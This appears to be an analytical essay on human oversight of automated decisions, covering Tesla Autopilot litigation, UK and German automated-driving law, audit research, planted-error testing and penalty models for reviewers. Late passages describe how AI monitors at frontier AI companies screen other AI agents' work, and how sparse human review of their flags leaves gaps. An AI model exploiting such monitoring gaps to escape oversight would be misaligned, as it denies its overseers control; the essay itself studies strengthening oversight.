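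Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon settled with McGee and sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla had led drivers to rely on Autopilot for protection it could not provide. According to the manual, Autopilot's steering function was meant for motorways and similar roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on other roads, including the one in Key Largo. The car monitored drivers' attention mainly by sensing their hands on the wheel. The plaintiffs also cited Tesla's marketing and public statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in its way.

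Tesla answered that McGee knew he had to watch the road and had accepted responsibility for failing to. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The company maintained that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. On this account, Autopilot did not cause the crash, and the same death would have occurred if a driver in an ordinary car had bent down for a phone at 62 mph.

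The two accounts of McGee's beliefs are compatible, because he could have known that Tesla required him to watch the road and still have thought the car would protect him during a lapse. The IIHS survey of owners suggested that people can know a rule and still not follow it. McGee's testimony is imperfect evidence, because people who have caused a death have reason to remember trusting the car. But he had already settled, so he had less to gain financially by shifting the blame.

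McGee's use of the accelerator was a bigger problem for the plaintiffs, because someone who presses the pedal is driving the car to some extent, whatever he believes about the software. The plaintiffs needed the jury to accept that McGee would have behaved differently if Tesla had restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored him more closely or described the system more modestly.

### How the jury reached $243 million

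On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found that the car's design was defective, that Tesla had failed to warn adequately of its dangers, and that both had contributed to the harm. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. This compensation covers harm such as Angulo's injuries and the family's bereavement. Tesla owed only the part that matched its share of the fault:

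$129 million × 0.33 = $42.6 million

The jurors then awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. This award was against Tesla alone, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce it. The two sums total just under $243 million, so Tesla, with a third of the fault, faced a bill larger than the plaintiffs' entire loss.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) presents the award as contradicting the jury's finding that the driver was primarily responsible. The foundation, a pro-business legal group, argues that punitive damages exist to punish wrongdoing. But punitive damages depend on how bad the defendant's conduct was, not on its share of the fault. A jury can consistently find that a driver was very careless and that a manufacturer knowingly took an unacceptable risk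 with thousands of drivers like him. The foundation separately says that the evidence did not show such conduct by Tesla.

The size of the award is easier to challenge. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit is $387 million if it is based on the plaintiffs' full loss, which would allow the $200 million award, but $128 million if it is based on Tesla's share. After the verdict, Tesla argued for the lower figure, which would have reduced its total bill to about $170 million.

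Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026. According to Electrek, she ruled that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The foundation and a coalition of business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July, and the appeal was still pending in August.

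The coalition's main argument concerns what manufacturers owe inattentive drivers. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) says the brief asks the court to reject a "duty to adopt non-standard automotive features". If the court agreed, a manufacturer could defend a weak driver-monitoring system by showing that most competitors' systems were no better. Under Porter's test, the question would instead be whether better monitoring was worth its cost.

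There is good evidence that stronger safeguards were feasible. Before the Key Largo crash, Cadillac was already selling Super Cruise, which used a camera to check where drivers were looking and worked only on mapped motorways. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that six manufacturers, including Tesla, find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. It is less certain that such safeguards change what drivers believe, since Super Cruise users were even more willing than Autopilot users to treat their cars as self-driving. A camera might still have detected McGee looking away to find his phone, even if he had completely misunderstood his job.

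### What these cases settle

In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. NHPR describes this as probably the first felony case against someone using partly automated driving. The man pleaded no contest and received probation. The criminal court treated him as the driver even though Autopilot was on, but the victims' families could still sue Tesla.

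These outcomes do not establish a rule, such as that operators get convicted and companies pay. Vasquez's guilty plea sets no precedent, because no judge had to decide what the law requires of a safety driver or whether Uber's decisions reduced her guilt. The California driver's plea sets no precedent either. Prosecutors can cite both pleas as examples, but courts need not follow them.

A jury's verdict binds only the parties to the lawsuit. Another jury could hear almost the same evidence about Autopilot and find for Tesla, as two California juries did in 2023 in cases about different crashes. Judge Bloom's rulings may persuade other judges but do not bind them. Federal trial courts in the Eleventh Circuit's three states would normally follow a published decision by that court, but Florida's own courts have final authority over Florida's product liability law.

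The Benavides jury also blamed the driver, assigning McGee twice as much of the fault as Tesla. That split offers some support for Awad and Levine's forecast that juries would be lenient with manufacturers. The $200 million award against Tesla does not support it, and one verdict is a poor test of the forecast in any case.

The verdict does show that a driver's carelessness doesn't necessarily end a case against the company that designed the driver's job. In the terms of the expectation gap, the jury found deficient performance by McGee and deficient standards at Tesla. If the verdict stands, other manufacturers will have a strong financial reason to check whether their customers are watching the road. Uber faced no comparable public judgment because it settled with Herzberg's family before a jury heard the case.

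### Defining the duty before the crash

In all three American cases, lawyers argued after a death about what the person in the driver's seat should have done. Britain and Germany have instead created legal roles that specify in advance what a human must do while a car drives itself.

| | User-in-charge (UK) | Technical supervisor (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the person is** | In the car, in a position to take the controls | Usually in a control centre |
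| **Main duty while the car drives itself** | Be ready to take over when the car demands it | Assess manoeuvres that the car proposes, and deactivate the car when necessary |
| **Must the person watch the road constantly?** | No | No |
| **In force?** | Not yet | Since July 2021, with detailed rules since July 2022 |

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the user-in-charge immunity from criminal offences that arise from the way the car drives itself. If an authorised car speeds or runs a red light while its self-driving feature is on, the user has not committed the offence. The company that obtained the car's authorisation answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The user is still responsible for other matters, such as insuring the car.

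The immunity has limits. When the car reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a "transition demand", which gives the user a set period to take control. When that period ends, the user is responsible for the driving again, whether or not they have responded, so the length of the period is very important. Under international technical rules for automated lane-keeping, the driver generally has at least ten seconds before the car begins its own emergency stop, compared with the fifth of a second Vasquez had.

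The immunity would not have covered Vasquez or McGee. Under the Act, a car drives itself only if nobody has to monitor it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. That monitoring was Vasquez's whole job, and Tesla required it of McGee. This is a sensible limit on the immunity, but drivers then need to know whether their car requires monitoring, so the Act creates offences for marketing that could confuse people about whether a car can drive itself.

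The Act does not protect British drivers yet. It became law in May 2024, but the government plans to implement the full system, including the immunity, in the second half of 2027. It planned to open a separate permit scheme for pilot taxi and bus services sooner, in spring 2026. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, in force since 2021, makes insurers compensate victims when a car causes a crash while driving itself, but it covers only cars that the government has officially recognised as able to drive themselves.

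Germany's technical supervisor works more like the remote assistants of American robotaxis, though with more formal powers. When the car can't continue without, for instance, crossing a solid line to get around an obstacle, it sends the supervisor a proposed manoeuvre and the information needed to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to allow the manoeuvre. The supervisor must also deactivate the car when its systems signal that this is necessary, respond to reports of technical faults, and contact the passengers if the car has stopped itself for safety. In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor acts as a gate when the car proposes a manoeuvre and as a switch during the rest of the journey.

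Under German law, the car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop without help, and the supervisor's duties mostly begin with a signal from the car. The supervisor is not expected to spot a pedestrian whom the car has missed. This division of work is realistic, but like the benefits software that refers only doubtful cases, it relies on the software to detect when a person is needed. In Tempe, the software took more than four seconds to identify an emergency. A supervisor who waited for a signal from such a car would have learned of the danger even later than Vasquez did.

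Since 2017, German law has allowed the driver of a highly automated car to turn their attention away from traffic while the system drives. The driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts them to, or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used as intended. The second condition makes the duty less certain, because a driver who is allowed to look away may miss circumstances that later seem obvious to a judge.

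The German supervisor can still be liable for their own carelessness, but the vehicle's keeper, usually the company running the service, must insure against that liability. The keeper is also liable to victims without proof of fault. A supervisor who wrongly approves a manoeuvre is therefore unlikely to have to pay for the harm alone. The law does not specify how many vehicles one supervisor may handle, so a company could assign more requests than one person can judge carefully.

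## Measures that could narrow the gap

British and German law defines what a person must do while a car drives itself. Most overseers' duties aren't set by a law like this, so improvements have to come from their employers, regulators or contracts. A measure that helps with one part of Porter's gap may not help with the rest. For example, a better-trained reviewer at the benefits agency would still not see the 9,500 unflagged files.

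### Telling people what nobody checks

The cheapest remedy for unreasonable expectations is to state publicly what the overseer does and does not check. The benefits agency could write in its letters: "Software decided your claim. A person checks the decisions the software is unsure about, which is about one in 20. Nobody has read your file unless this letter says so."

Accountants have tried for decades to correct the public's expectations of auditors, with mixed results. In *The audit expectation gap*, Quick (2020) reviews nearly 50 years of research, most of it surveys. The two remedies that get the most attention are teaching people what auditors do and lengthening the audit report to explain it.

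Teaching people about auditing often narrows the gap. Pierce and Kilcommins found that Irish students who took an auditing module or course misunderstood auditors' duties, liability and reports significantly less afterwards. In the United States, Gramling, Schatzberg and Wallace found that a course changed some of their students' views, but significant differences from auditors' views remained. In Bangladesh, Siddiqui, Nasreen and Choudhury-Lema found that audit education narrowed the gap, but that lessons on accounting scandals gave students some new unreasonable expectations. All of these students had weeks of teaching, whereas a claimant might spend a minute on a letter. Quick considers education promising but thinks nobody can educate millions of people who rely on audits.

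Longer audit reports have had less consistent results. In 1991 Hatherly, Innes and Brown tested one on British MBA students. It changed their perceptions but also raised their expectations about matters it did not mention (a halo effect). In 1997 they reported that a longer report had narrowed the gap without creating a new one, although on some points readers moved further from the auditors' view. In Australia, Monroe and Woodliff found that new wording removed some disagreements and created others. Leung and Chau found that bankers in Hong Kong came closer to auditors on the topics the report covered, but warned that the gap might widen in the long run. Quick adds that respondents to such surveys can easily guess what the researchers are looking for, which may bias their answers.

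Because of the halo effect, a letter that describes in detail how carefully the reviewer checks doubtful files could leave claimants thinking that the benefits agency handles every file with care. The sentence about files nobody reads is therefore the one to keep if the agency has room for only one. Investors make a similar mistake. Bedard and colleagues found in 2012 that many American investors, including professionals, wrongly believed auditors had checked information outside the financial statements.

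A truthful letter may lower claimants' trust in the agency without correcting any payments. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites an online experiment by Aoki in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. Claimants may react the same way. Some of that trust was misplaced, so losing it does little harm. But claimants who distrust the agency may also appeal against correct decisions, and staff would have to find time to review those appeals.

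### Filling in the oversight template

Deficient standards are harder to fix, because someone first has to notice that a duty is missing. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, offers a template for this, with fields for the AI's task, the people and tools that oversee the AI, and the steps they follow. For the benefits reviewer, the main entries might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
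|---|---|
| **Task** | Decide 10,000 claims a week. The main risk is wrongly stopping or cutting a payment. |
| **AI system** | Decides every claim and flags 500 as doubtful. Known weakness: 200 wrong decisions a week go unflagged. |
| **Oversight task** | Correct wrong decisions in flagged files. Current result: 120 of 200 corrected. |
| **Oversight technology** | A screen that shows flagged files and highlights some fields. |
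| **Oversight personnel** | One reviewer, who can reverse a decision but cannot stop the software. |
| **Oversight organisation** | Less than five minutes per file. No route for reporting repeated errors. |
| **Monitor** | Every flagged file, every week. |
| **Assess risk and decide** | No written rule on which errors matter most. |
| **Intervene** | Correct the decision before it takes effect. |

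Gaube and colleagues recommend completing the oversight fields not only for the reviewer but also for "systemic" oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many decisions, and "compliance" oversight, in which someone enforces legal and contractual duties. The benefits agency would have to leave both additional sets blank. It could fill in the systemic set by having an analyst read 100 randomly chosen unflagged files a week. At current error rates, the analyst would find about 20 wrong decisions in ten weeks, enough to suggest whether the errors cluster in, say, decisions that stop a payment, and so whether the reviewer should see all of those.

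Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people officially shared the oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. The trials show that the template can expose gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether overseers then caught more errors.

Completing the document properly takes people who know the work, the software and the rules, and a small agency may not have them. The agency could also fill in every field accurately, change nothing, and present the document to a regulator as proof of good oversight.

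### Planning for reviewers who fail

Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can trust a government more easily when they can vote it out or take it to court. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight, mainly in public bodies.

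| Principle | What it means for oversight | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Justification** | Show that overseers are competent, preferably by testing them | People may disagree about what a fair decision is |
| **Periodical mandates** | Rotate outside auditors so that they do not depend on one client | New auditors know the system less well |
| **Collective decisions** | Have more than one person decide | Groups can amplify their members' mistakes |
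| **Limited competence of institutions** | Divide powers so that oversight bodies check one another | Power may move to a less able body |
| **Justiciability and accountability** | Let people complain, appeal or sue | They need to know how the oversight failed |
| **Transparency** | Publish how oversight works and how well overseers do in tests | Lay readers must be able to understand it |

The effects Laux expects are predictions from democratic theory, not results. The principle of collective decisions is the easiest to examine with numbers. One example is the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, though the rule does not apply yet. Laux objects that two people are almost always too few if the aim is greater accuracy, and that there should be a third.

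Suppose each of the agency's reviewers, working alone, corrects 60% of the wrong decisions in flagged files and overturns 5% of the correct ones. If they judge independently, the result depends heavily on the voting rule. The figures are rounded.

| Who must agree to change a decision | Wrong decisions corrected (of 200) | Correct decisions overturned (of 300) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 120 | 15 | 95 |
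| Either of two reviewers | 168 | 29 | 61 |
| Both of two reviewers | 72 | 1 | 129 |
| Any two of three reviewers | 130 | 2 | 73 |

A second reviewer makes things worse if both must agree before changing anything. But if either can make a change alone, two reviewers leave fewer errors than a majority of three, because people in this example miss errors far more often than they see errors that aren't there. The biometric rule gives this stronger protection, since either person can block action on a match by refusing. Laux's objection to pairs is therefore too broad.

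However, the assumption that reviewers err independently is optimistic. Two reviewers with the same training will tend to miss the same errors, and if each relies on the other to be careful, the agency gets little extra protection for the second salary.

### Evidence before use

Before an agency uses software in a decision, Green would require it to explain in a written report whether software belongs in that decision and whether research shows that the proposed human oversight works. If such evidence is missing, the agency should produce it by testing people and the software together.

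On the question about software, Green would first ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the software has done in rigorous tests. Calculating a rent payment needs little judgement, so a well-tested program could do most of it. Green warns that too much human involvement in such cases may lower the quality of decisions, as it would if the benefits reviewer read all the unflagged files. Deciding whether a family faces exceptional hardship needs a lot of judgement, so people should make that decision alone if the software is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people should generally lead and use software only where rigorous research shows that it helps.

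Requiring the officials who chose the system to defend the report in a public review would shift responsibility to them from the human reviewer. If a planned oversight duty would catch few errors, the public review would also reveal this before anyone was harmed.

Green's proposal would slow agencies down, and the delay would harm people if the existing manual process makes more mistakes than the software would. A test also becomes out of date when the supplier updates the software. Laux favors the proposal where success can be workably measured, such as by injuries avoided, but warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty about contested values such as fairness. Green also cautions that even perfect oversight would not make an unjust system just, and might make it harder to oppose.

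### Planted errors

An employer can check how well a reviewer is doing the job by slipping known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports already do this with baggage screeners. Their software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to images of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

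The images also give screeners practice and feedback, which they would otherwise rarely get. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Among the benefits files, about 40% of the flagged ones contain an error but only about 2% of the unflagged ones do, so a reviewer assigned to the unflagged files might well become less likely to notice an error.

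A planted error is useful only if it resembles a real one. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 X-ray images with planted threats. Screeners at the airport normally caught 88% of the planted threats, but the raters judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

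Screeners can spot a fake-looking image without searching the bag carefully, so the 88% may overstate how many real weapons they would catch. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic. They didn't study whether airports that use the images stop more real weapons.

Software checkers have the same problem. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), researchers planted errors in the answers of an AI model that queries databases. An automated checker withheld every planted error of the simpler kinds and 70% to 90% of the others, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced on its own.

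Employers of AI overseers have been slow to adopt the tests that airports use. In November 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research proposed such tests for companies that develop advanced AI (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). At these companies AI monitors watch other AI agents and pass a few suspicious cases to human reviewers. Apollo has planted failures to test the monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has run or published a comparable test of the reviewers. They point out that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the regulator knows.

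The benefits agency could add 20 invented claims with errors to the reviewer's 500 files each week. Reviewing them would take about an hour and a half, and because the claimants don't exist, a missed error would harm nobody. If the reviewer caught 15 of the 20 in one week, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 51% and 91%. After ten weeks at the same rate, the range would narrow to between about 68% and 81%. Punishing reviewers for low scores would give them a reason to learn what invented claims look like instead of reading the real ones more carefully.

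### Time, independent information and freedom to refuse

A low score may reflect the demands of the job more than the reviewer's ability. In the exam-marking workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants often tried to check every answer in the 20 minutes they had, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workload at AI companies is much larger. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, of which people read about 50. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, reading them at that pace would take almost two years, though reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency.

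Limiting how many cases one person may handle can backfire unless the agency also adds staff. If a careful check of a benefits file takes 15 minutes, one reviewer can check 160 files a week, containing about 64 errors. If the other 340 files went out unread, even a reviewer who caught nine in ten of those errors would correct 58 a week, compared with 120 now. If the other files waited instead, the queue would grow by 340 claimants every week. For the limit to help, the agency would need a little over three full-time reviewers.

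Reviewers also need information that does not come from the system they are checking. A benefits reviewer who can see a tenancy agreement can notice when the software has copied a wrong rent figure from an old record. Collecting more documents takes time and intrudes on claimants' privacy. Reviewers could decide before they see the software's answer, which requires no new documents, but the experiments with heart sounds and trainee teachers gave conflicting results.

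A second AI system may provide less independent information than it appears to. Bauer cites research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models. In one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A reviewer who sees two systems agree may therefore be seeing a shared mistake. Other researchers have identified which family a model belongs to with 94% accuracy, so an outside auditor could check whether a supposedly independent system is closely related to the first.

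Finally, a reviewer who finds an error must be able to act on it without being penalized. Gaube and colleagues list authority and willingness among the conditions for intervening. UnitedHealth's coordinators had the authority to approve more care, but a target reportedly discouraged them from using it. The benefits agency could exclude refused decisions from its speed targets and promise not to discipline anyone for an honest refusal that proves wrong.

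The risk is that reviewers will override too many decisions. If the benefits reviewer overrode 20% of correct decisions in flagged files instead of 5%, that would add 45 errors a week. For claimants to be better off overall, the reviewer would have to catch more than 82% of the wrong decisions, up from 60%. Some agencies guard against this by requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override, a practice Green thinks researchers should evaluate. But if only overrides need paperwork, a tired reviewer will find it easier to accept the decision. An agency could also ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

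There is little direct evidence on how strict a workload limit should be, or on whether protecting reviewers who refuse leads them to catch more errors. An employer could gather some by planting errors before and after introducing either measure and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### How large a penalty courts will enforce

A customer may be unable to inspect the reviewers. For example, a hospital that buys scan readings from a company that uses AI wants to know that a competent radiologist can step in when the AI fails, but a correct report looks the same whether or not one could have stepped in. The company could promise to pay a fixed sum if a reading proves wrong. That promise would cost far more for a company whose radiologists can't catch the AI's mistakes, so a large enough sum is evidence that they can.

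In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer models how large a penalty businesses can agree on in a contract before courts refuse to enforce it. The model does not cover regulatory fines or damages for accidents.

For the promise to work, the sum has to make up for failures that the client cannot prove. If a failure costs the hospital €10,000 and it can prove only half of all failures, the sum must be at least €20,000, or twice the loss. The sum must also be no more than the company can pay and no more than a court will enforce. Write θ for the chance of proving a failure under normal conditions, and s for the share of that chance that disappears because the AI that produces the work and the AI that checks it make the same mistakes. The sum must then be at least

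1 / (θ(1 − s))

times the loss. With θ at 0.8 and s at 0.4, that is about 2.1 times the loss.

English courts enforce an agreed penalty unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer supposes that keeping capable human reviewers could count as such an interest. But courts would recognise that interest only where penalties can sustain real oversight, which penalties can do only if businesses expect courts to enforce them.

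Bauer makes three assumptions about this circle:

- A court that recognises the interest enforces the full penalty, which for England Bauer sets at four times the loss. Otherwise it awards only the loss itself.
- The court recognises the interest only if the penalty that businesses currently expect courts to enforce is large enough for the promise to work in that case.
- Cases differ in how large a penalty they need.

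Let m be the multiple of the loss that businesses expect courts to enforce, and F(m) the share of cases in which that is enough. Courts then enforce four times the loss in that share of cases and one times the loss in the others. The average, which becomes the new expectation, is

1 + 3F(m)

With Bauer's figures, an expected multiple of 2 is enough in 46% of cases, so the next expected multiple is 1 + 3 × 0.46, or 2.38. An expected multiple of 1.6 is enough in under 8% of cases, so the next one is only 1.23.

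| Round | Starting at 1.6 times the loss | Starting at 2 times the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.98 |

If businesses initially expect penalties above about 1.77 times the loss, their expectations rise to four times the loss, and companies can use penalties to show that their reviewers are capable. If they start below that level, their expectations fall to the loss alone, which is never enough to show this while some failures remain impossible to prove. Two countries with the same law and technology could therefore end up with very different penalties because their businesses began with different expectations.

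Insurance matters because a company can't credibly promise more than it can pay. In January 2026, insurers began excluding generative AI from some cover. If this left companies able to pay only 1.5 times the loss, expectations in Bauer's example would gradually fall below the dividing line by the third period. They would then stay at the loss alone, even 30 periods after the insurance returned. If the insurance returned after one period, expectations would recover. So it may be more useful to keep modest cover available throughout a crisis than to restore generous cover later.

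A computer has checked the proof that, under the same rules, expectations below the line cannot rise back above it. The weak point is the assumption about when courts recognise the interest, because Bauer knows of no court that has done so. The figures are illustrative, and random shifts in contract practice could eventually move expectations back above the line. Businesses can also avoid the penalty rules by writing the payment as a price adjustment, so in the model the harm never exceeds the cost of redrafting the contract.

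### Whether liability gives reviewers real power

The usual argument for stronger liability is that a firm that has to pay for its mistakes will spend money to prevent them, including on giving reviewers time and authority. Suppose a private firm did the benefits agency's work and owed €1,000 for every decision that a claimant could prove wrong. If claimants could prove one in five errors, a wider review duty that caught 75 more errors a week would save the firm €15,000 a week, so the firm would have a financial reason to adopt it if it cost less than that.

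Bauer's model supports part of this argument, since the prospect of paying makes the promise of human review believable. But it also implies that a larger penalty achieves nothing if the firm cannot pay it or a court will not enforce it. Making failures easier to prove may do more. In the model, if failures become 10% easier to prove, the dividing line falls from 1.77 to 1.54. The AI Act's rules on keeping logs should help once they apply. So should the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which eases the burden of proof when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025.

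Who is liable for failed oversight also matters. Laux suggests considering claims against overseers themselves, as patients can already bring against doctors, when oversight fails through intent or negligence. That might make a careless reviewer more careful. But a reviewer with 500 files and no say over the software can't get more time or expand their assigned duty, and may respond to the risk of a claim by overturning anything that looks risky. The employer can change those conditions, so the argument about real power applies much better to the employer.

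Employers could also respond in cheaper ways than giving reviewers more power. A firm that expects legal claims could have reviewers sign a statement that they checked every case, which would help the firm defend itself more than it would help customers. It could also withdraw the service, or keep fewer records so that failures are harder to prove. Neither Bauer nor Laux measures how often firms would do these things instead.
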